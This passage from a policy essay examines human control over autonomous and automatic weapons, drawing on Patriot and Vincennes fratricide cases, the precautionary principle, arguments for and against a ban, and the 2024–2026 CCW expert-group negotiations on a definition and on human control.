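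Commanders can make up for this by limiting when and where the weapon may fire. At the ICRC's 2016 expert meeting, one speaker described C-RAM, which protects bases against rockets and mortar shells. Its computer uses constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft to set the zones in which the weapon will fire. Commanders switch it on for limited periods, and its rounds self-destruct. The speaker said no harm to civilians had been reported in eleven years. Much of the control here comes from the zones and the short periods, which do not depend on an operator's reactions.

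Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, works at longer range. Eighteen countries operate it, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. A battery has a radar, a control station with two operators, and several launchers. According to MIT Technology Review, the computer classifies each object as an aircraft or a type of missile, mainly from its flight path, and shows the result to the operators as an icon on a screen. The station can also send a coded radio challenge, called "identification friend or foe" (IFF), which equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically.

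A Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode fires only when an operator authorises it, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who has worked on air defences for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that automatic mode gives operators few points at which they can influence an engagement. Engineers adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but they used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles in 1991 and the Army came to rely on it.

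Requiring operators to approve targets does not always give them much more control. Bode and Watts point out that when an engagement runs at machine speed, approving a target can amount to having a limited time to veto it.

### The Tornado

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The operators had seen the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, got no reply and fired. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that they had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

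The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the long series of failures that the British inquiry found. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still coming from the United States, so it relied on a neighbouring battery to relay messages by radio and did not have a full picture of the air traffic.

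The Ministry of Defence estimates that the crew had about one minute to decide, and thinks the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds, perhaps counting from a later moment. Even a full minute would have helped little without information from another source, such as a message from headquarters that two Tornados were due. The software had already treated the missing IFF reply as a sign of a hostile missile, so the operators learned almost nothing new when they sent their own challenge and got no reply.

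The crew's training also discouraged them from waiting. The inquiry judged them fully trained, but their training had focused on recognising generic threats, not on spotting false alarms, and had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 25 March, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot received an accurate warning, but it could not show whose radar had locked on. The pilot took the battery for an enemy one and attacked it. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the pilot bombed a radar. Nobody died in the attack.

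After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone returned it to "ready". On 2 April, according to Hawley, radar interference produced a false track that the software classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order acted as a command to fire. The Register (2004) reports that two Patriots brought down the F/A-18 of Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk.

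There was no ballistic missile, and Hawley explains that the interceptor, which switches on its own seeker near the end of its flight, found the F/A-18 instead. Commanders had required a human action between detection and firing, but the person who took it either did not know or had forgotten what it would do. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He had warned the Army about automatic mode since 1992 and is not a neutral witness, but an official review also found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic.

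### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

In that review, the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period. American Patriot units made eleven engagements in all, so two, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft.

A very accurate classifier could produce the same result. Suppose the software recognised every real missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile. Across 41,000 friendly flights, it would raise about two false alarms, alongside nine correct ones. When an operator saw a missile symbol, there would be almost a one in five chance that it marked a friendly aircraft. The true share of false alarms was probably higher, because a reporter who accompanied Patriot batteries described operators seeing targets that did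 not exist.

A crew that believed a missile was coming at it could still think it sensible to fire. Telling operators to be more suspicious does not help them distinguish the two friendly aircraft from the nine missiles. The Defense Science Board therefore recommended repairing the IFF system, which had also performed poorly in many exercises, and improving information sharing between air defences, as well as giving operators more control.

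### Automation bias and loss of skill

Automation bias is unwarranted reliance on an automated system. Hawley writes that it leads operators to stop monitoring the system properly and to accept its recommendations without thinking. Patriot crews had reasons to do both. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified objects, but their training did not cover this. The Army board found that the training consisted of "rote drills" and did not develop judgement, and that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

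Operators who only monitor a system also lose skill, because they get little practice at running an engagement themselves. When something unusual happens, they notice it later and take longer to regain control. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for a study after the shootings, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After the 1991 war, the Army had made the loss of skill worse by giving operators less training and using less experienced crews.

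Hawley's team relied on inquiry documents, interviews and observation of training, so it cannot measure how much automation bias contributed to each death. A later field test of revised Patriot software gives more direct evidence. Crews again attacked friendly aircraft in conditions like those of 2003, but their training had gone badly, so the test does not separate its effects from those of the software.

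### The Vincennes, where people decided

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. Bode and Watts base their account on the Pentagon's investigation. The ship's highly automated combat system, Aegis, could not determine an aircraft's type, so the crew had to make that judgement. They decided that the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards the ship. The captain fired about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar.

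The display correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but a senior officer who could have checked it did not. Aegis had also automatically changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who used the old number would have seen data on the American aircraft, and the captain did not know about the change. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its officers knew that a year earlier the captain of another American ship, the Stark, had not fired on an Iraqi aircraft, whose missiles then killed 37 sailors.

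The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, had the same radar data and held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. This is good evidence that a person can catch such a mistake, but the Vincennes case shows that a person can also miss it. The Patriot operators who shot down the Tornado believed a wrong classification, while the Vincennes crew misread a correct display. A rule requiring human approval of each shot would not have saved the airliner, but it might have saved the F/A-18, since nobody meant to fire at it.

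### How far Bode and Watts's evidence goes

Bode and Watts studied 28 air-defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. They compiled a catalogue from manufacturers' publicity, defence ministries' publications, think-tank reports, news stories and existing databases. For each system they looked for the response time in automatic mode and the number of targets it could handle at once, as rough signs of how much was left to people. They also examined the Patriot shootings and the downing of three airliners: the one hit by the Vincennes, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran in 2020.

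Bode and Watts conclude that human control has become "meaningless" in some targeting decisions. Operators cannot deliberate at the speed of air defence systems, and each software upgrade has left them with a smaller but more difficult job. In Tehran, for example, the Iranian operator tried to get permission to fire, could not reach anyone, and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. The operator fired, and all 176 people on the aircraft died. Bode and Watts argue that such practices have gradually led armed forces to accept a minor role for people, without governments debating it. They would require operators to understand how the system selects targets, know the situation, and be able to question its recommendations.

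The accidents are strong evidence that human control can become nominal, but they do not show how often this happens, because Bode and Watts chose cases that had gone wrong. The response times are weaker evidence. A weapon that can fire six seconds after detection may give its operator much longer in manual mode, and Bode and Watts acknowledge that crews' operating rules are mostly secret. The mode used in two of the airliner cases is also unknown. Iran's claim that the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile suggests manual mode, because automatic classification would probably have told the two apart. Poor information and fear may explain that attack better than automation.

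A formal requirement for a human decision can mean little. Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before ballistic missile defences use lethal force, but nobody has defined the phrase. Hawley says that in practice people treat "a warm body" at the control station as enough.

### The lives these defences save

Defenders of automatic operation have a strong reply in Patriot's 2003 record. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot batteries engaged all nine of the missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and no missile caused damage or deaths. Officials had made similar claims about the 1991 war, saying that Patriot destroyed 79 per cent of the missiles fired at Saudi Arabia, but a congressional report put its overall success rate in that war below 9 per cent. The 2003 figures are more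 credible because other sensors observed eight of the interceptions. However, the missiles fired in 2003 were relatively slow.

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this made Patriot effectively unusable, because a ballistic missile often arrives before permission can. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles. Large missile salvos would overwhelm people who had to approve each shot, so Hawley still supports a high level of automation against them, as long as crews learn when to trust the system and when to check it.

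Better machines and procedures would have prevented some of the deaths. After the Tornado inquiry, the RAF began work on a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure and on an IFF check after take-off. The Army taught operators to question the software's classifications. Narrower criteria for classifying an object as a missile would also reduce false alarms, but if they were too narrow, the system would miss a real missile flying slightly slower than expected.

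Air defences still misidentify friendly aircraft. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an American cruiser shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in December 2024 and that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026. Human error alone could have caused either incident, so neither is evidence against automation in particular.

### A month on watch and a minute in flight

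The user of a sensor-fused shell may have more control than a Patriot crew, even though nobody can stop the shell after firing and the crew can abort a missile in flight. A BONUS shell is active for about a minute, and its commander can have a drone crew look at the vehicles before firing. A Patriot battery left on for 30 days is active for about 43,000 times as long, and nobody can know on the first day which aircraft will come near it. Its commander depends on people to recognise mistakes as they arise, often within seconds and from the same data that misled the software.

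Limits set in advance can protect aircraft without relying on an operator's reactions. One limit is to use automatic mode only while a missile attack is expected, much as C-RAM crews switch their weapon on for short periods. Air forces can also route returning aircraft away from the batteries. The Tornado followed the published procedure for returning to its base, and the Ministry of Defence found that it might have taken a different route if the people who wrote that procedure had considered where the Patriots were.

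## The precautionary principle as a reason for restraint

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army already knew from tests that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified objects. For many other weapons that select targets by sensor, nobody has published how often they select the wrong one. Governments can wait for that evidence or limit the weapons without it. The precautionary principle is the best-known argument against waiting. It applies to government policy, unlike a commander's legal duty to take precautions, which applies to each attack.

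### From the environment to weapons

The usual wording of the precautionary principle comes from Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. For example, a government that suspects a factory of poisoning a river cannot put off a cheap filter just because chemists have not yet proved the link.

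A memorandum to CCW delegates, Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), applied this reasoning to weapons. IHRC is the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School. The argument has five steps:

1. Principle 15 mentions only the environment, but governments can adapt its wording to other kinds of harm.
2. Fully autonomous weapons threaten civilians with serious and irreversible harm.
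3. Nobody has proved that better technology will remove the threat, and nobody has proved that it won't.
4. A treaty would cost little compared with the harm it might prevent.
5. Governments should therefore act now, by banning the development, production and use of these weapons.

The memorandum by Human Rights Watch and IHRC concerned future weapons that "do not yet exist". It included weapons whose human supervisor has so little influence as to be in effect out of the loop, and excluded remotely piloted drones. But Fleming (2025), in *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons*, points out that weapons able to identify and attack targets automatically have been in use for more than 80 years, beginning with torpedoes such as the American Fido of 1943. Applying the precautionary argument to sensor-fused shells or the Harpy therefore extends it beyond the weapons the memorandum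 addressed, and some of its steps are weaker for these existing weapons.

### The three conditions

A civilian's death is a serious and irreversible harm, but every weapon can cause it. On irreversibility, the memorandum argues that governments would find it hard to give up the technology once armies had it, especially if their rivals had it too. This argument is more convincing for some weapons than for others. France gave up its M26 rockets, and the US Navy withdrew its Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile. A government can also count and destroy shells, but software that recognises trucks on video is much harder to withdraw because anyone with a copy can make more and load them onto cheap drones.

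Neither side can prove what future technology will do, but the same is true of almost any invention, so precautionary action also needs some positive reason to expect harm. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice adopted another tribunal's useful test of "plausible indications of potential risks". Weapons that choose targets by sensor meet this test. Patriot's software misclassified a friendly aircraft as a missile, wind seems to have carried warheads into a Yemeni fishing village, and a munition that responds to engine heat will also respond to a bus engine.

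To argue that a ban is a cost-effective measure, Human Rights Watch and IHRC count the expense of negotiating and enforcing a treaty. They expect a ban to be cheaper to monitor than detailed rules, and they include the money governments would save by not buying the weapons. In this part of the argument, they leave out what an army would lose by not having them. That loss could matter more than any of these expenses, since a force without a weapon it needs may lose soldiers or a town full of civilians. This is the weakest of the three steps, and much of the later dispute is about how to account for that loss.

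### Weak precaution, strong precaution and the burden of proof

Principle 15 rules out a lack of full scientific certainty as an excuse for delay. It doesn't oblige a government to act, as Human Rights Watch and IHRC acknowledge, and a government can still cite other reasons for inaction, such as expense. They contrast it with the Wingspread statement, issued in January 1998 by treaty negotiators, activists, scholars and scientists. Under that statement, when an activity threatens human health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The threat need not be serious or irreversible, and the passage they quote does not require the measures to be cost-effective.

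Suppose an army owns a munition that detects only heat, and nobody knows how often it would fire at buses. Principle 15 does not let a defence minister reject a limit on its use just because that rate is unknown, but the minister may still reject the limit because it would leave a border undefended. The Wingspread statement, the strong version of the principle, requires the minister to take some precaution but does not specify how much is enough. The minister could ban the munition, prohibit its use near roads, or add a warning to the gunners' manual.

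The memorandum also requires whoever wants to do something that might harm the public to prove that it will not. Principle 15 does not contain this rule, which matters greatly when evidence is missing, because the side with the burden of proof then loses. Critics who had to prove that a warhead fires at buses would fail, since they have no warheads to test, and the army would keep its munition. If the burden falls on the army instead, somebody must test whether the warhead rejects buses and publish the result. Human Rights Watch made much the same demand about sensor-fused weapons in 2008. Shifting the burden also removes a manufacturer's incentive to avoid tests that it expects to go badly.

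No army can prove that a weapon "will not be harmful". A workable rule would require evidence that the weapon endangers civilians no more than the methods it would replace, though this is also hard to show. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* objects to critics who treat reliability as a simple measure. A sensor that makes no mistakes in a hundred desert trials may make many in a village with tractors, so a manufacturer can at most show that the weapon is safe enough for a particular kind of use.

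### Regulating risk without an agreed definition

Lawyers can also borrow from environmental law without asking for a ban. *Autonomy and uncertainty* (Bhuta and Pantazopoulos, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty about autonomous weapons. People disagree about what autonomy is, do not know when or how weapons will become more autonomous, and cannot predict how robots and computers will behave in unstructured, fast-changing surroundings.

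Delegates have often treated defining autonomous weapons as the first task. Bhuta and Pantazopoulos think this hides the more urgent questions. If one defines an autonomous weapon as a machine that finds and fires at targets while obeying all the laws of war, almost every legal question becomes an engineering question. A lawyer can only reply that the weapon is lawful if the programmers' claims are true. The definition leaves out what has to happen before the weapon is used, such as what tests it must pass, who verifies the results, and who authorises its use.

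They propose that states draw on the principles of international environmental law when they review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. States could do this without waiting for a new treaty, because the duty to review already exists. A reviewer who found no data on buses could refuse approval, or approve the munition only for use away from roads. But Article 36 requires states to determine only whether existing law would forbid the weapon's use, so precaution could change how reviewers handle missing facts but not the rules they apply. The reviews are also a weak basis for restraint. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) reported that fewer than 30 states were known to have a review process, and that none was known to have disclosed a review that rejected a weapon.

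In the doctoral thesis *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, Saxon (2016) treats precaution as part of due diligence, the care that a well-run government can reasonably take. A state would have to keep people involved in judgements about complex values, such as proportionality, and monitor how the parts of a weapon interact after it enters service. A manufacturer would compensate people harmed by its negligence, by analogy with the rule that polluters pay for pollution.

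Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, adapt a method from the UN's climate panel. They would judge a weapon by how likely and how severe the harm is, how good the evidence for those estimates is, and how much risk the people concerned will accept. A very unpredictable weapon that could do only negligible damage might then be acceptable. The method usefully makes assumptions visible, but somebody has to decide who sets the acceptable level of risk. Blanchard and colleagues admit that a global community is difficult to define for this purpose. Villagers under a loitering munition and the government that launches it would probably set very different limits.

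### Doubts about the principle's legal status

Human Rights Watch and IHRC call precaution "a general principle of international law". This is doubtful even in environmental law. Lawyers disagree about whether the principle has become customary law, and Pedersen (2014), in *From Abundance to Indeterminacy*, argues that both sides misunderstand it. Pedersen also notes that the International Court of Justice rejected the argument that precaution had shifted the burden of proof in a 2010 ruling on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river.

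In its 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice said that precaution guides the interpretation of the climate treaties but is not a separate obligation under them. Precaution also helps determine how much care a state owes under its customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. A state that disregards plausible signs of danger has not taken due care. The opinion concerns environmental law and does not make precaution a rule about weapons.

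Saxon offers some support for an extension. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights held that Romania should have assessed and reduced the risks of a gold mine that used sodium cyanide, although nobody had proved that the chemical caused the applicants' illness. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the deaths of British sailors because it had not warned ships of a minefield in its waters. Neither case concerns an uncertain danger from weapons, since the Romanian one was about pollution at home and Albania knew about the minefield.

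The doubts about the principle's legal status matter a good deal in a lawsuit against a government under current law, but much less to the memorandum's main purpose, which was to persuade governments to make new law. Diplomats need a good reason to write a treaty, but not an existing legal duty, and precaution can be a good reason to limit a weapon whether or not it is legally binding.

### When restraint has risks of its own

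Banning a weapon can also lead to deaths. Human Rights Watch quotes two legal scholars, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who oppose a ban because weapons might one day "reduce risks to civilians by making targeting more precise". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticizes the precautionary principle more generally in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues that most decisions carry risks on every side, so a strong version of the principle forbids both acting and not acting, and gives no guidance. It seems to give guidance only when people overlook some of the risks.

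Suppose a government expects a war in which its choice of policy will affect how many civilians die.

| Policy | Deaths if the weapons turn out to spare civilians | Deaths if they turn out to endanger civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the weapons | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Ban the weapons | 4,000 | 4,000 |

A government that wants to avoid the worst case compares the worst figure in each row and bans the weapons, because 4,000 deaths is fewer than 10,000. A government that wants the fewest deaths on average needs to know how likely each column is. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the weapons will endanger civilians, allowing them leads to an average of 2,800 deaths, and the government should allow them. If the chance is 40 per cent, the average is 5,200, and it should ban them. At 25 per cent, the two policies lead to the same average number of deaths. Both governments therefore ban the weapons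 when the chance is higher than that, but they disagree when it is lower.

The philosopher John Rawls suggested in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that it makes sense to look only at the worst case when one has little idea of the probabilities, cares little about doing better than the guaranteed minimum, and could face an intolerable outcome by choosing otherwise. The first and last conditions may well hold here. The second does not, because a government that bans the weapons may be giving up the chance to save 2,000 lives, and it should care about that. This is a serious problem for any argument for a ban that rests on the worst case alone.

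Sunstein in effect disputes the bottom row. If a ban would make the army shell towns with ordinary artillery instead, deaths under the ban might be 12,000 in both columns, and allowing the weapons would then be better by either method.

There may also be a policy between the two. Suppose the government allows the weapons only for short searches of places that people have just checked, and that this leads to 3,000 deaths if the weapons spare civilians and 4,200 if they don't. The worst case is only slightly worse than the ban's. This policy also has fewer expected deaths than either of the others whenever the chance that the weapons endanger civilians is between about 15 and 83 per cent. The range depends on these numbers, but a limited policy would appeal to a government that cannot estimate the chance closely.

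Human Rights Watch replies that an army can get most of the benefits without autonomous weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons can be just as precise and keep soldiers out of danger, and missile defence can rely on simpler automatic systems, which it considers more predictable. It adds that engineers would improve autonomous weapons by trial and error, putting civilians at risk in the process.

A weapon can be precise while a human still chooses its target. A drone that locks onto a truck chosen by its pilot, for example, needs no authority to choose another. But requiring a human decision sacrifices some military effect where jamming cuts the pilot's link before anyone can recognise a target, or where a battery has to hit six tanks before they drive away. Whether civilians are better or worse off as a result depends on what the army would do instead, so applying the precautionary principle means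 comparing the actual alternatives rather than assuming that a ban is the safe choice.

### Whether a ban would bind only the scrupulous

Anderson and Waxman also expect bans on military technologies to fail. Other critics quoted by Human Rights Watch predict that states would refuse to join a ban or would not comply with it. A ban might then leave only careless governments with the weapons.

Human Rights Watch and IHRC answer that a ban stigmatises a weapon, so that even a government outside the treaty suffers politically for using it. Their example was Syria, which agreed to give up its chemical weapons in 2013 after international criticism. The example now looks weak, because Syria was also facing a threat of American air strikes, and international investigators later found that its forces had used sarin again in 2017. Their argument about dictators is stronger. Soldiers sometimes refuse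 to fire on their own people, and autonomous weapons would remove that check, so letting the technology spread could help the governments that would ignore any rule.

Other treaties have a mixed record. Most governments joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, including some that had once called a ban impossible, and many destroyed their stocks. But Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have recently withdrawn, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined.

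Cheating would also be easier to hide. A mine stays in the ground for inspectors to find, but nobody who watches a loitering munition strike can tell whether a person or its software chose the target. This objection applies to rules on use as well as to bans. Human Rights Watch argues that a ban is simpler to enforce because inspectors don't have to check whether each use met the conditions. That is true if they can identify a banned weapon on sight, but not if a banned drone differs from a permitted one only in a software setting.

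A government can protect civilians from its own weapons without its enemy's cooperation. An army that refuses to release sensor-fused warheads over a busy road spares the people there from those warheads, whatever the other side does. Whether the enemy shows similar restraint matters most when holding back would mean losing a battle.

### Blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines

Supporters of early action often cite the ban on blinding lasers. In October 1995, before any army had begun to deploy them, CCW members agreed to prohibit the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. According to Human Rights Watch and IHRC, it was unclear whether such weapons broke the existing rules against indiscriminate attacks and superfluous injury. Revulsion seems to have been the deciding factor. At expert meetings the ICRC held between 1989 and 1991, one participant said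 it would be impossible to introduce the weapons at home "because public opinion would be repulsed".

The ban on blinding lasers shows that governments can ban a weapon before it has victims, but it is weaker evidence for precaution under scientific uncertainty. People knew what a blinding laser would do to an eye, but not how many armies would use one. With autonomous weapons, people disagree about whether civilians would be better or worse off. The laser ban was also narrow, covering only weapons made for the cruel purpose of blinding people. Armies could still use other lasers, such as the one that marks a target for a Brimstone missile. Nor did it ban development or production, which the 2013 memorandum would ban. A ban on selecting targets by sensor would cover far more weapons, including some that armies already depend on.

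By contrast, most governments banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, after armies had laid them for decades and surgeons had treated victims in many countries. The evidence was overwhelming, so nobody had to appeal to precaution. The precedent instead shows the harm in waiting for such evidence, because every year of delay left more mines to clear.

Governments could have foreseen much of this harm without statistics, because a child weighs enough to set off a mine. With other weapons that choose targets by sensor, governments can also often tell from the target profile which mistakes are possible, although only tests or experience can show how common they will be. The mine treaty also left anti-vehicle mines legal, so governments treated weapons that work in much the same way differently according to what sets them off.

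The lack of victims is also a political problem for campaigners. Berenike Prem, writing for the academic blog Duck of Minerva, observes that unlike most earlier disarmament campaigns, this one had no photographs of victims or testimony from survivors. Campaigners used the uncertainty to argue for urgency, while reluctant governments used it to ask for more research. By insisting that "killer robots" did not exist yet, campaigners also helped those who wanted to call regulation premature. Campaigners can avoid this problem by pointing to weapons already in service, but then they have to argue about those weapons' actual record.

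### What precaution implies for weapons with a record

When armies have already used a weapon, governments can base restrictions on what is known about it. In Yemen, warheads came down around a village 1.5 km from the port that was the attackers' apparent target. An air force that keeps such bombs could refuse to drop them within a few kilometres of houses unless it has good wind measurements. Nobody has published how often BONUS fires at civilian vehicles, so a cautious army would use it only where a drone crew has just checked for them, and would relax that rule if good tests justified it.

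Testing cannot resolve every uncertainty. For example, more trials of the Harpy's seeker would not show who will be standing beside a radar hours after launch. The sensible precaution in that case is to limit the weapon's operating time or area, or to maintain a working link to someone who can call it off.

When a weapon has little or no record, a government has less evidence to match restrictions to. It could instead require a person to approve each target until the evidence shows that less control is safe. This requirement would suit drones whose software can select people or vehicles on a street. Amoroso and Tamburrini's graded scheme similarly makes a high level of human control the default and allows exceptions only if other governments accept them.

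Matching restrictions to known harm can come too late, because investigators can rarely prove that a weapon hit a bus because of its sensor. Requiring approval until the weapon is shown to be safe can amount to a ban if nobody specifies what evidence would be enough. A government could avoid this by setting the test in advance. For example, it could require a fixed number of passes over buses without firing at one, and repeat the trials for each kind of terrain and each major software update. Manufacturers would complain about the expense, with some justification, but they are selling the weapon on the strength of its sensor, so it is reasonable to ask them to show that the sensor works.

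The public may be more receptive to this approach than to either extreme. In a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans cited by Human Rights Watch and IHRC, 68 per cent of those with a view opposed the move towards fully autonomous weapons. Many who answered "not sure" preferred caution "in the absence of information", which suggests better information might change their minds.

### The further premises a ban needs

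The precautionary principle supports acting before the evidence is complete, but that action could be a limit on use rather than a complete ban. Justifying a ban also requires arguing that weaker measures would fail, that a ban would not cause comparable harm, and that enough governments would comply.

Human Rights Watch mainly defends the premise that weaker measures would fail. Supporters of cluster munitions used to say that armies could lawfully fire them at an isolated target in a desert. Armies then used them in populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. The argument is that once a weapon is in the arsenal, a desperate commander will use it wherever it seems useful. This history is a good reason to distrust rules that depend on self-restraint in battle, but it does not show that every limit fails. According to the ICRC, armies have mostly kept close-in guns and other automatic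 defences to places and targets where they endanger few civilians. Those weapons are much less useful for attacking towns, which suggests that limits hold best when the weapon's design supports them. For example, a munition that can search for only four seconds requires less self-restraint from its user than one that can circle all day.

The premise that a ban would cause no comparable harm is easier to defend for some weapons, such as drones that hunt people in cities, than for others, such as automatic missile defence. Supervised drones could do most of what the banned drones do, but an army without automatic missile defence might be unable to protect a town from attack.

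Some opponents of autonomous weapons would ban them because they believe it is wrong in itself for a machine to decide to kill a person, since it cannot understand what a life is worth. Prem reports in Duck of Minerva that campaigners have gradually moved from predictions about consequences to this kind of argument. If they are right, their objection would stand even if a manufacturer proved that its weapon never mistook a civilian for a soldier. The moral argument therefore doesn't depend on future tests, but the precautionary principle cannot support it, because it does not rest on uncertainty.

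## What governments are negotiating

Precaution can justify limiting a weapon as well as banning it. Governments have spent three years trying to write limits that every CCW party could accept. Their Group of Governmental Experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report contains "a set of elements of an instrument", which are not binding themselves but which governments could later use to write either a treaty or a non-binding agreement.

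### A definition that turns on capability

Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes paragraph 25 of the report, which describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be able to find, choose and strike a target, causing loss of life, without its human operator taking part.

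Just before governments adopted the paragraph, In den Bosch stated the group's understanding of it for the record. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that the test is what a system can do, not its primary function or the purpose its designers had in mind. Governments had considered wording about purpose and function but had not adopted it. Defensive weapons and older weapons are therefore not exempt. The description covers Patriot, because it has an automatic mode, and a loitering munition that can work either with a pilot or alone, whichever mode its user has chosen. Rules built on the description would apply to such weapons, but meeting the description doesn't make them unlawful.

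The description excludes a weapon if the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack have themselves determined the "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation they have identified. The exclusion does not apply if they have determined only a class of targets and the system picks from it. Nigeria was among the states that wanted the word "specific", according to another United Nations transcript.

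The battery that fires BONUS at six tanks beside a wood tests these clauses well. The shell combines a weapon with sensors that operate together. Each submunition can identify a vehicle by its heat and shape, select it and fire at it. The hit can kill the tank's crew, so the words about loss of life apply even though the target is an object. Nobody intervenes after the gunners fire. The shell therefore meets every part of the description, but the exclusion probably applies because the drone crew has identified a particular formation, which is almost exactly In den Bosch's example. If the commander instead fires into four woods where tanks might be hiding, the submunitions select from a class of targets and the attack is covered.

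The United States reached much the same result for its own forces when it defined a target group in 2023. In the draft elements, though, this result is hard to reconcile with the chair's test, because the shell has the same capabilities in both attacks. One solution is to apply any duties on testing and legal review to the shell itself, since some of its uses are covered, and to apply duties on use attack by attack. Governments would have to settle this, because otherwise a manufacturer could avoid testing by saying that its customers only fire at formations they have seen.

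During the talks, governments also discussed an addition that would have made the exclusion much narrower by requiring personnel to determine the moment of engagement as well as the target. A delegate quoted in a third United Nations transcript objected that a person who has determined the target has already made the critical judgement, regardless of when the weapon carries it out. The addition would have brought even the attack on the six tanks within the description, because the gunners choose when to fire the shell but not when the submunition fires its slug. In den Bosch mentioned only who determined the group when explaining the exclusion.

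The Harpy is clearly covered when its user launches it without a particular radar in mind. Whether Brimstone's kill-box mode is covered depends, as it does under the American directive, on whether the officer has identified a particular column. A drone that can only hold a lock on the truck its pilot picked is not covered. If it can also switch to another truck, it probably is, because it has that capability even when nobody wants it used.

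Sari has a different worry, about the words "operating together". The chair's June draft, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), referred to "functionally integrated" components, which suggested parts that a weapon needs in order to work. A missile battery, for instance, can use data from a weather station but doesn't need it to fire. In den Bosch said the new words mean the same. Sari doubts this, and thinks any sensor or computer that could contribute to an attack might now count as part of a weapon and need a legal review.

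That would inconvenience the weather station's operators. But the looser wording has an advantage, because it can cover the linked systems Roff described, in which no single part both selects and attacks targets.

### Control without the word "meaningful"

The chair's draft of December 2025, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A month earlier, *CCW MSP 2025 WP.5* (2025), a paper in favour of starting negotiations, had noted "growing convergence" around it. The elements in the adopted report require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, as In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting the following week. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of that meeting, is the fullest record of what governments thought of the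 report.

Campaigners noticed the change of vocabulary. UNODA lists a side event at the September session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. The best clue to the reasons for the change is Türkiye's statement that week that it was willing to accept references to control and human judgement, on the understanding that they create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia calls human control important but wants each state to decide its form and methods. The United States has long preferred "appropriate" levels of judgement.

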